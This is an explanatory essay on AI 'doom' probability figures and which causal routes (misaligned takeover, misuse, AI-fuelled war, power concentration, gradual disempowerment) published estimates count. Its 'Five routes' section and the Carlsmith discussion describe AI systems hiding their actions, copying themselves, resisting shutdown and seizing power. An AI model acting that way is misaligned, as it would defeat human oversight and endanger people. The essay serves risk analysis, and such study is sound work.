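# Which causal routes count toward an AI doom figure

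## What is an AI doom figure, and by which routes could AI lead to catastrophe?

An AI doom figure, or P(doom), is a person's or group's stated probability that artificial intelligence leads to human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. Researchers, company heads and forecasters state such figures in interviews and surveys. Few people outside the field took notice until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that drew over 110 million views on the social network X. The news site Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described the panic that followed as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction.

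The term p(doom) at first had a wider meaning. Its earliest known use is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. The programmer Tim Tyler wondered there why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant the probability of the world ending from any cause. AI researchers later adopted the shorthand, and it spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the technology's dangers. According to the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)*, many people still use the term for nuclear war and climate change as well.

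The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic voices on AI risk, wishes people would stop using the term "p(doom)". This surprised the post's writer, who had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less coined it. Yudkowsky would rather hear what minimum policy each person thinks would prevent extinction.

### A personal probability

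A doom figure is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone expects doom. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, because human extinction has none. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that a stated percentage does not mean that doom has come about in that share of comparable cases. Hinton, who has given figures himself, called such estimates wild guesses and gut feelings in a remark to CNN that Axios quoted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

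Two people need some definition of probability to compare even their gut feelings, and the standard definitions don't work for the end of the world. Economists often infer a person's probability from the bets that person would accept, but a bet that the world will end is worth nothing, whatever the buyer believes, because nobody could collect on it. Forecasting contests score people on how close their predictions came, but a contestant could answer zero every time and keep the top score, because nobody would be left to score the forecast that proved wrong.

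The forum post *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* defines a doom figure with a thought experiment. A genie has a wheel that dooms the world with probability *p* and saves it with probability 1 − *p*. A person may spin the wheel or leave the world on its present course, which they think ends in doom with probability *q*. Spinning is the better choice only when *p* is smaller than *q*, so the person's doom figure is *q*, the value of *p* at which they stop being willing to spin.

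Unlike a bet, this method works even if nobody survives to settle the question. But because the wheel replaces the whole future, someone who fears an asteroid or a natural plague will accept a riskier wheel, and the resulting *q* then includes dangers that have nothing to do with AI. The wheel measures belief in an outcome, whatever its cause. It also leaves "doom" undefined, as a commenter on the post points out. According to the commenter, Elon Musk regards a permanent loss of human control without extinction as a good outcome, an age of abundance.

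Most careful writers define doom as an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Such a loss could come from a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, or a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. It may also include a future in which people live well but AI systems make all the important decisions. The forum post *Quick polls on AGI doom* reports that many longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future, regard that last case as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rises fast. Many others would find it strange to group it with extinction.

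A person's doom figure can vary greatly depending on which outcomes they count as doom, even if their expectations stay the same. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everybody but keep a few thousand people alive for study could honestly give a figure close to zero if they take "doom" to mean strictly extinction. *Taboo P(doom)* also objects to lumping extinction and disempowerment together because preventing them plausibly requires different measures. A commenter there traces the habit to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose notion of existential catastrophe covers both.

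### Route and outcome

A causal route is the chain of events by which AI leads to the catastrophe. People can agree on what the catastrophe is and still have different routes to it in mind.

AI could lead to extinction by an engineered pathogen in several ways. An AI system that has escaped its developers' control could design the pathogen and arrange its release to remove human opposition. A terrorist group could get the design from an obedient AI and spread the disease itself. Or two states could go to war, and one could release a weapon that its laboratories had developed with AI's help. The virus and the death toll might be the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Better control of AI systems might prevent the takeover, while stopping the terrorists would require an AI that refused to help them, and preventing the war would require diplomacy.

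Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, uses this distinction to sort catastrophes that do not come from an AI takeover. Martin first asks whether humans go extinct and, if so, whether weapons killed them directly. Extinction by AI-driven weapons goes under "war" if it happened in an AI-driven war, and otherwise under "decay", Martin's heading for the ways in which AI makes civilisation more fragile. Two catastrophes with the same weapons and death toll can therefore go under different headings because different events led to them.

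One route can also end in more than one outcome. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, has written, according to Axios, that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment (better methods of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). He added that most people could then die. Someone who counts only extinction would draw a different figure from his view than someone who counts any permanent loss of control.

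### Five routes

**Misaligned takeover.** AI systems acquire goals in training that their developers did not intend, and nobody notices or manages to correct them. The systems get better at long-term planning and at hiding what they do. They copy themselves, gain access to infrastructure or weapons, resist shutdown, and take control of the world against human wishes. This could happen faster if AI first helps build much stronger AI before anyone understands the result. The AI causes the harm and no human intends it, although the developers may have been careless. The systems need not aim to kill people, since people may die because they are in the way of another goal. Axios cites the International AI Safety Report of 2026 for the view that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, but also notes recent cases of AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously.

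**AI misuse** is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. For example, a group wants to kill on a large scale but lacks the expertise to make a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. AI supplies the missing knowledge, the group carries out the attack, and the damage spreads further than anyone can contain. The AI does what its users ask, and they intend the harm, though perhaps not human extinction. Some authors use "misuse" more broadly, including Martin, who applies it to every catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, such as wars and dictatorships. Here it has the narrower sense.

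**AI-fuelled war.** AI could make a war between humans more likely or more destructive. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the clearest worked example. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, which requires missiles and submarines that the enemy cannot find. AI that analyses sensor data well enough could reveal where they are. In a crisis, a government that fears losing its weapons would then have a reason to fire first, even if it wants only to defend itself. The fighting need not involve any AI. Martin adds that AI could speed up the invention of weapons worse than nuclear ones, that automated command systems could miscalculate, and that rival states could come to believe that whoever leads in AI will win everything. The governments and armed forces involved may intend to fight, but hardly any of them intend to destroy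 humanity.

**Power concentration.** A small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. A state, company or alliance gets far ahead in AI, turns its lead into military and economic dominance, and uses AI to watch people and shape what they believe. This is an existential catastrophe only if the control becomes permanent, so that nobody can resist the rulers or replace their values. The group intends to rule, though it may sincerely believe its rule is beneficial. Martin also describes a more innocent beginning, in which a government sets up surveillance it needs to stop rogue groups from using dangerous AI, and officials later extend it to other ends. In that case, the people who set up the surveillance may not have intended to gain lasting control.

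In **gradual disempowerment**, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, with no single seizure of power. A firm hands some of its decisions to AI because AI makes them faster and more cheaply. Its competitors do the same or go out of business, and ministries and armies face similar pressure from rival states. Each handover may look sensible at the time, but after enough of them, people no longer hold the positions from which they could change course. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone points to stories of this type, in which competent people without any ill will hand over control because they cannot otherwise stay economically and militarily competitive.

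These routes overlap. Whittlestone's examples describe failed alignment, in which control passes slowly to systems with the wrong goals, so they could also be classed as misaligned takeover without a dramatic moment. The five routes also don't cover everything. In one of Martin's scenarios, hackers aim a computer virus at an enemy's financial system. It spreads through AI systems that banks, hospitals and armed forces all rely on, leading to economic collapse and political instability. The hackers wanted to hurt one country, and the worldwide damage doesn't fit any single route on the list.

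### How classifications of AI risk draw the lines

Researchers were categorising the dangers of AI before doom figures became popular, mostly to help prevent them. The broadest division has two parts. According to Axios, experts generally worry about people weaponising powerful AI or losing control of it. Academic writers similarly distinguished misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, from accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended.

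Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing risks into accidents and misuse missed a great deal, because both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that push people towards dangerous choices. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but the network's interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to bring the war about.

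People who focus on misuse want to change a malicious person's motives or access, while those who focus on accidents want engineers to be more careful. On the structural view, changing one person's behavior often leaves the danger in place, just as keeping one hiker off a slope that is ready to avalanche does little to make it safer.

Structural causes can also lie behind what looks like an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive. Neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes this well. A commenter on the post *Why I hate the accident vs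 misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent harm that nobody intended between the two. Another commenter, under Whittlestone's post, prefers lawyers' finer scale, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident.

Whittlestone argues that if structure is a way of looking at risks, and any risk can have structural causes, then it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Someone giving a doom figure therefore cannot exclude "structural risk" as if it were a separate category. Whittlestone does think that "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI deserve their own name. In these cases, the last step before the harm need not involve AI. One example is a nuclear war that starts because AI has exposed hidden submarines.

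A 2023 scheme instead divides AI risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use and rogue AIs correspond roughly to AI misuse and misaligned takeover. AI races and organisational risks come earlier in the causal chain, so they are not routes in the same sense. A race between companies or armies could lead to gradual disempowerment by rushing people into handing decisions to AI, but it could also lead to war or the release of a poorly tested system. Poor safety practice inside a laboratory could allow a misaligned system to escape or a dangerous one to be stolen. These categories are useful for deciding where to intervene, but they don't tell a forecaster which catastrophes to include in a single number.

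Two people can agree on the probability of every future event and still report different values of P(doom). Suppose they give the same probabilities to a takeover by misaligned AI, a plague released by a terrorist, a nuclear war that AI helped to bring on, and a slow loss of human influence. One reports the chance of a takeover as P(doom), while the other reports the chance that any of these things happens. Published figures differ in scope in much the same way, often without explanation. Which chains of events should count towards an AI doom figure, and how much difference does the answer make?

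## Which routes do the best-known figures count?

Most of the carefully worded doom figures count misaligned takeover and little else. The people who gave them usually said so in an abstract, a footnote or a note above an interview, but others can easily drop that qualification when they repeat the number. Most of these figures date from 2019 to 2022, so they may not reflect what the same people think now.

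Besides route and outcome, two figures can differ in their deadline and their assumptions, such as the assumption that somebody builds highly capable AI. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap between them comes from route. For example, a probability of extinction by 2100 and a probability of losing control to AI by 2070 differ in both outcome and deadline.

### Takeover only

Several of the later figures build on Carlsmith's (2021) argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divides the case for fearing misaligned AI into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

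1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. (65%)
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. (80%)
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. (40%)
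4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth, because of problems with their objectives. (65%)
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The four probabilities shown, which Rose Hadshar lists in a later comparison of forecasts, multiply to about 14%. Carlsmith put the whole argument at roughly 5%, so he must have given the last two premises a combined probability of a little over one in three. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He calls the number highly unstable and mainly hopes the breakdown will help people see where they disagree.

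Carlsmith's premises cover only unintended power-seeking that comes from problems with the systems' objectives. AI misuse, AI-fuelled war and power concentration fall outside the argument whenever the AI does what its owners want. Carlsmith says that he is addressing "a very specific type of worry" and that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways.

Within that limit, Carlsmith counts many routes besides a sudden coup by one machine. Many systems could leave humans powerless while competing with each other. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. The systems could use biological or nuclear weapons, or influence dictators and terrorists. They could also gain power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. His argument can cover a catastrophe in which a misaligned AI manipulates a terrorist into releasing a plague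 to weaken human opposition.

This narrow count therefore includes gradual disempowerment if the AI systems are quietly gathering power for their own purposes. It excludes cases where they faithfully follow instructions and people lose influence anyway, because the premise about faulty objectives fails. Carlsmith also sets aside a future in which humanity knowingly decides to share power with AI. He objects to AI systems imposing that future on people who have lost control of them.

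The six premises do not cover every misaligned takeover. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives. A system might also seek power while lacking one of the abilities in the first premise. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, he would add a couple of percentage points for such cases.

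In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its assumptions about AI. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* described two dangers. One was loss of control, in which AI systems acquire undesirable objectives and take power from humans. The other was concentration of power, in which people with a lead in AI misuse it and do lasting damage to humanity's future. Beckstead gave a probability only for loss of control, which he put at 15% if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. By AGI he meant AI that can cheaply replace human labour in any job, or that changes the world as much as such AI would.

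Beckstead gave the 15% as his own estimate rather than the whole fund's. He wrote that he was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis and would probably change his mind if someone showed that the probabilities of its premises should be much higher or lower. He thought Carlsmith's total might be somewhat low.

An essay that moved the 15% down to 7% or up to 35% could win half a million dollars. The fund had said it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI, but one commenter pointed out that an entrant who proved it was could not win any of the prizes. Beckstead confirmed this and explained that the fund wanted to begin with something it could communicate and judge relatively cleanly. So a strong case that AI-assisted dictatorship was the greater danger could not win, because it would not change any of the probabilities the prizes were based on.

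The fund's staff resigned when FTX went bankrupt, and Beckstead thought it very unlikely that anyone would receive the prizes. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, held a smaller contest with $225,000 in prizes. The foundation asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe "due to loss of control over an AGI system", again assuming AGI by 2070, and the question didn't include power concentration.

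The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also worked through Carlsmith's premises. He assigned his own probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, then decided that he had set one too low and that his answer should be about 4%. Shah's, Carlsmith's and Beckstead's estimates support each other less than three separate investigations would, because all three men were judging the same argument or relying on it. Agreement about that argument is also no evidence that misuse or war adds little to the total risk.

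### How Shah's figure lost its scope

Shah is better known for a more optimistic number. In AI Impacts' August 2019 interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI "will not cause human extinction by adversarially optimizing against humans". He was referring to an AI system that comes into conflict with people because its goal differs from what they want. His guess assumed that longtermists did nothing further to prevent the danger, and he gave it before adjusting for other researchers' views.

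In the forum discussion *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a commenter who had been collecting estimates of AI risk complained that everyone seemed to include different things. The 90% figure from Shah's interview had already appeared with three different meanings. The interviewer had asked how likely things were to go well by default, without extra safety research. The post announcing the interview gave 90% as the chance that AI systems would be safe. The interview summary gave it as the chance that humanity would avoid extinction from a conflict with AI.

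These can't easily all be true. If there is a 90% chance that things go well and a 90% chance that AI doesn't drive humanity extinct, extinction accounts for all of the remaining 10%. That leaves almost no probability for a future in which humans survive but AI has ruined their prospects. The commenter thought this claim was much too strong.

Shah replied that the version about extinction was the best of the three. At his request, the interviewers had noted in the transcript that he was considering only AI systems that pursue "goals that are not our own". He hadn't chosen this scope deliberately, but looking back, he thought he had a reason for it. The question concerned the effect of safety research, and he expected technical research to help mainly against AI with the wrong goals. For wider dangers he had more faith in people's ability to coordinate.

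When questioned further, he confirmed that he had left out a future in which AI can serve only some groups of people, whose values then prevail over everyone else's. That is close to power concentration.

Shah warned against taking the number too seriously. At another time of day, or after a slightly different question, he might have said 80% or 95%, but probably not 70% or 99%. He was far less certain about other routes. The commenter had asked about existential catastrophes that AI might cause without extinction, but Shah later realised that his first answer covered bad outcomes that involve no conflict between AI and humans. He could imagine putting the chance of such an outcome above 90% or near zero, depending on how people's "actual" values were defined. Subtracting 90 from 100 and calling the result Shah's P(doom) leaves out both his uncertainty about the number and these other routes.

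By December 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He expected people to see problems coming and thought they could already work on some of the underlying difficulties, such as overseeing systems more capable than themselves. He still saw some risk at the point when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over, because their earlier good behavior might not continue. Like his 2019 views, these are about misalignment, so a listener can infer little from them about what he expects from misuse or war.

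### Ord's "unaligned AI"

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that unaligned artificial intelligence has about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His estimates for other dangers included about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and he put the total risk from all sources at 1 in 6.

The AI entry mostly counts a narrow set of routes. Ord says he concentrated on an AI system seizing control of the future because he found that the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also lists other threats, including a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful systems, but he doesn't make clear whether the 1 in 10 covers them.

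Michael Aird, a researcher who later built a database of such estimates, identified three things Ord might have meant. The 1 in 10 may cover every way in which AI could cause a catastrophe. It may cover only takeover because Ord considered the other routes negligible, although he listed another danger at one in a billion, so "negligible" would have to mean extremely small. Or Ord may have thought the other routes were substantial but not estimated them. In that case, his probability of a catastrophe from AI by any route is higher than 1 in 10, and nobody can tell from the book how much higher.

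The missing probability may be elsewhere in Ord's list. He sorted most dangers by what does the damage, so a plague that terrorists designed with AI could belong under engineered pandemics. A dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power forever could belong under "other anthropogenic risks", a group that he put at about 1 in 50 and that includes dystopian scenarios. A reader who wants a broad count from Ord would have to guess how much of each entry to add to his AI figure.

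Ord and Shah both put the risk at 1 in 10, but under different assumptions. Ord's figure allows for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, and if it does arrive he puts the risk at about 1 in 5. Shah's figure assumes no action by longtermists. He reasoned that if their work could halve the danger, his figure without that assumption would be 1 in 20. When he compared his estimate with Ord's, Shah concluded that they didn't disagree much, though his own arithmetic implies a twofold difference.

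| Figure | Date | Routes included | Routes excluded | Unclear or unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: about 5% by 2070, later over 10% | April 2021, raised May 2022 | Misaligned takeover, whether sudden or slow, by one system or many | Misuse, war and power concentration in which AI does what its owners want; a handover that humanity knowingly chooses | None of the five routes |
| Beckstead: 15% if AGI arrives by 2070 | 2022 | Loss of control to AI with undesirable objectives | Power concentration, which he lists as a separate problem | AI misuse by terrorists; AI-fuelled war; gradual disempowerment by obedient systems |
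| Ord: about 1 in 10 within a hundred years | 2020 | An AI system seizing control | None explicitly, though pandemics and nuclear war have entries of their own | AI misuse; gradual disempowerment; power concentration |
| Shah: about 10% for extinction, without further action by longtermists | August 2019 | Conflict with AI that pursues goals other than ours | All other existential risks from AI | Whether a slow takeover would count |
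| Shah: 3% to 4% by 2070 | After April 2021 | The same as Carlsmith | The same as Carlsmith | None of the five routes |

### Figures that leave the route open

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent AI would itself kill everyone, regardless of who builds it or what they intend. That places them among those who count only AI takeover. But the title makes a conditional claim and gives no probability that anyone will build such a system. Someone could agree with it and still report a low P(doom) because they expect governments to ban superintelligence in time.

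People who state a percentage in conversation may define it no further than the interviewer's question did. This matters for prominent figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whose remarks reach many people who will never read a report like Carlsmith's. What the number can cover depends on the few words around it. If a speaker gives the chance that AI "wipes us out", the number could include a plague released by a terrorist with AI's help, but not a permanent dictatorship, since its subjects are alive. If the speaker talks about AI "taking over", the number excludes the terrorist's plague and includes a future in which people live comfortably under the rule of machines. If the speaker says only that things might go "badly", the number could cover any of these outcomes.

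A doom figure also depends on which outcomes the speaker considers bad. If Musk really would welcome a comfortable future under AI control, his figure would presumably exclude it, though Carlsmith's could include it. A speaker may also have no exact event in mind, since a gut feeling about AI needn't distinguish harm from a rogue system from harm by a reckless government. It's safest to label an undefined percentage "scope unstated" rather than assume it covers only AI takeover or every causal route.

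Some people explain what they count, but choose the boundaries to fit the particular question. In the forum polls on AGI doom mentioned earlier, one respondent put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, assuming that AGI is developed. The respondent gave some weight to gradual disempowerment and also worried about wars between AI systems in which humans would be collateral damage. The respondent was also worried about nuclear wars and engineered pandemics before AGI, but did not count them.

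That exclusion follows from the question, which asked what would happen given AGI. It also removes one of the more plausible forms of AI-fuelled war, in which two states fight because each fears that the other is about to build AGI first. If the war destroys civilisation before either succeeds, AI will have had a large part in the catastrophe, but every estimate that assumes AGI, including Beckstead's, leaves it out.

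The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne approached the problem from the opposite side in their paper *AI Survival Stories*. They asked how humanity might survive, and found four main ways. The science may prove too hard, so that AI never becomes extremely powerful. Humanity may ban the research. Extremely powerful AI may arrive but have goals that keep it from destroying humanity. Or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that have dangerous goals. Doom requires all four safeguards to fail. If each had an even chance of failing once the ones before it had failed, P(doom) would be one half multiplied by itself four times, or about 6%. (These numbers only illustrate the method.)

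In a footnote they decline to weigh the different means of destruction, such as military weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. This is reasonable for their purposes, since a person can judge whether a ban on AI research will hold without knowing how an AI would otherwise have destroyed humanity. But a route also includes who or what causes the destruction. Their argument assumes that AI systems do, which settles whether some cases count and leaves others in doubt.

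If an extremely powerful AI obeys a terrorist, its goals don't keep it from destroying humanity, so the safeguard that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call alignment has failed. Yet the AI is perfectly aligned with its user, and many writers would class the result as misuse. The three philosophers count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy in which AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Rule by a human dictator through obedient AI doesn't obviously fit any of these.

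They also leave out a "mere loss of control", in which AI systems govern humanity politically but let people run their own lives. That future could well count as an existential catastrophe under Carlsmith's premises. The three philosophers also look ahead a few thousand years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070. Their figure could be higher than his because of the longer period or lower because of the stricter outcome, and a reader couldn't separate these effects from the two percentages alone. They acknowledge that a stricter notion of doom lowers its probability and invite readers to substitute their own terms.

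### Side by side

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published one of the more careful collections of AI risk figures after a 2022 forecasting tournament. The 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

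Hadshar set other people's estimates next to these numbers for context. The extinction row has 10% for Ord, 5% for Carlsmith, 5.8% for the Future Fund and 0.0005% for a writer named Fodor. The highest is 20,000 times the lowest, which appears to show that the people on the list disagree wildly about whether AI will kill everyone.

Ord, Carlsmith and Beckstead all count futures in which billions of people survive without power over their own fate, whereas the tournament's forecasters had to answer "no" for such a future. Hadshar explains in the footnotes that Ord's definition is strictly broader than the tournament's and that his estimate covers the period to 2120. A reader who skips the footnotes may think that the Future Fund was fifteen times as worried as the superforecasters about the same event.

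This also affects which arguments count against which figure. Some forecasters in the tournament doubted that AI could cause extinction, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to spend the many resources needed to kill them. That is a serious objection to a high probability of extinction, but it barely weakens Carlsmith's argument, since people in remote places can survive and still lose all influence over the future. Someone could accept the objection completely, give the tournament a figure near zero, and still agree with Carlsmith's 5%.

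The Future Fund's 5.8% is derived from Beckstead's 15%, which assumed AGI by 2070. The lower number allows for the chance that AGI arrives later or never. Beckstead had put the probability of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those points gives about 39% for 2070, and 39% of 15% is 5.8%. The conversion is sensible, but someone who knows only one of the two numbers could easily think the other came from a different person. When the organisers asked superforecasters after the tournament to assume AGI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, from 0.225% to 1%.

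Carlsmith appears in the table twice. The row for extinction lists his 5%, which he had already raised by the time the tournament began. The row for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years lists 14%, the product of the probabilities he gave his first four premises. But the fourth premise concerns damage of more than a trillion dollars, which AI systems could cause without killing anyone if they stole from banks or seized computer networks on a vast scale. The 14% is therefore a poor guide to how likely Carlsmith thought mass death was, and he may never have estimated that.

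The table also draws on a forecasting-platform question about AI "failure-modes" and on an older estimate that covers only superintelligent AI. A deliberate attack using a working AI might not count toward either. The tournament's own question was broader in this respect, and forecasters discussed mechanisms including biological and nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. So the column mixes routes as well as outcomes, deadlines and conditions, and no single correction would make the numbers comparable.

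Michael Aird had this problem with his database. When a new survey of AI safety researchers came out, he compared its results with about fifteen earlier estimates. He warned that most weren't directly comparable, because people had defined the risk differently and attached different caveats, but said he would mostly compare the numbers anyway. He noted some of the differences in brackets. Carlsmith had considered one type of scenario before 2070, Shah only conflict between AI and humans, and Paul Christiano only one kind of alignment failure. An estimate from a 2008 conference covered only extinction by superintelligent AI.

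The survey's results ranked around fourth highest on the list, which puzzled Aird because many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. He considered several explanations, including random noise, unusually pessimistic respondents, and differences in definition, but none seemed to him large enough to account for the gap. He may have been right to doubt that definitions explained it all, but he couldn't use his list to check whether people still disagreed when estimating the same event, because nearly every estimate on it differed from the survey in more than one respect.

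The commenter who distinguished the three versions of Shah's 90% had already suggested that some organisation design a survey to collect everyone's estimates in a form that was easy to compare.

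## How much does a figure change when more routes are counted?

Among the few people who have published separate figures for separate routes, the total is often a little more than twice the figure for takeover alone. The ratio ranges from about 1.3 to about 5, and part of the increase sometimes comes from counting milder outcomes as well as more routes. Both figures in each ratio need to come from the same person, because two people may disagree about how likely takeover is.

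### Forecasters who split their own figure

In 2023, Paul Christiano gave one of the most detailed splits after people misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He put AI takeover at 22%. He defined takeover as AI systems governing the world, with people having failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. The 22% combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over with a 7% chance that those systems don't but later build smarter ones that do.

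Christiano then added 9% for the death of most humans without a takeover, for example through terrorism or a more destructive war. He added another 15% for other ways humanity could irreversibly ruin its future while technology is changing fast, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. His total for the first ten years after somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete was therefore 46%, or 2.1 times the takeover figure.

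The last 15% adds a different outcome as well as more routes. In these futures most people survive and AI systems don't rule them, but humanity has still wasted its prospects. Someone who defines doom as either mass death or rule by machines would stop at 31%, which is only 1.4 times the takeover figure. Christiano's estimates for mass death alone keep the outcome the same. He put the chance that most humans die within the ten years at 20%, including 11 points from takeover, so counting the other routes multiplies the figure by 1.8.

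It is debatable whether all of the 46% belongs in an AI doom figure. Christiano thought AI might speed up other technologies, one of which might then kill everyone. He wouldn't call such deaths "from AI", though he doubted most people would find the distinction comforting. A commenter asked what to call the whole 46%, since much of it wasn't from AI in Christiano's sense. The commenter put this total at 80–90% and had previously thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. Much of their apparent disagreement had arisen because the commenter took Christiano's takeover figure for his total.

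Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, a swing about as large as the change from adding routes. He has also become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That statement covers one route and gives no percentage. If his takeover figure has risen and the rest has not, his ratio is now below 2.1.

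Another commenter on Christiano's list sketched a split in which the other routes hardly matter. The commenter set aside a third of the probability for outcomes that fit none of the categories. Within the remaining two thirds, the commenter gave misuse a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If it didn't, there was a 40% chance that AI would become able to take over the world before anyone solved alignment. This works out to 24% for takeover and 31% for doom, a ratio of 1.3.

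The commenter considered the world very robust and thought only an active effort could ruin its future. A misaligned AI would make such an effort, but wars and economic upheavals are not aimed at that. Christiano agreed that the world is fairly robust against extinction, but thought it less robust against takeover and other failures, because nothing outside the world would correct them. People who expect societies to recover from their mistakes will therefore tend to add little to their figure for the other routes, even if they fear takeover as much as Christiano did.

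The AI researcher Andrew Critch added much more. He gave a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result. He gave an additional 50% chance to what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which humanity avoids that outcome but gradually cedes the Earth to AGI. Companies would automate one industry after another until the automated industries could sustain an economy without people. Pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict would then kill everyone. His total is an 85% chance that everyone is dead by 2050, which is 2.4 times his figure for loss of control.

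Both of Critch's numbers are probabilities of extinction, so the whole rise comes from the added route. He thinks humanity would gain little from controlling the first AGI systems and doing nothing else. He gives humanity a 65% chance of getting past the danger from those systems, but expects extinction in about three quarters of those cases, which adds 50 percentage points to his figure. He wants people to keep economic power over machines, partly by sustaining industries that care for humans, such as healthcare.

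When a reader asked whether the two dangers overlapped, Critch replied that he had already accounted for the mixed cases. If humanity loses control of an AGI and automated industry then kills everyone, he counts the extinction under loss of control, because nobody could have averted it after that point. His 50% for industrial dehumanization covers only cases without a loss of control, so he can add it to the 35%. Someone with the same expectations could count the mixed cases under industrial dehumanization instead. Their figure for loss of control would then be below 35%, and the ratio of the total to that figure would be above 2.4, but the total would still be 85%.

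The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog starts from a far lower takeover figure. In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he multiplied five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- Someone builds superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
- More sophisticated methods fail too (30%).
- No alarming near miss leads people to shut the AI down (40%).
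- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

The product is 2.6%, which he calls his p(doom). He also put the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future at "maybe about 8%". If the two don't overlap, his total is about 10.6%, about four times his p(doom). The ratio is uncertain because he worked out the first number step by step but only guessed at the second. He was sure only that the second was between 2.6% and 10%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to almost 5.

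Bentham's Bulldog called himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have looked into the topic, citing, among other evidence, AI experts' median estimate of about 5% in 2023. His own 2.6% covers only misaligned AI, while the experts were asked about extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances in general. His 2.6% is about half their median, but his figure for the broader set of routes is about twice their median.

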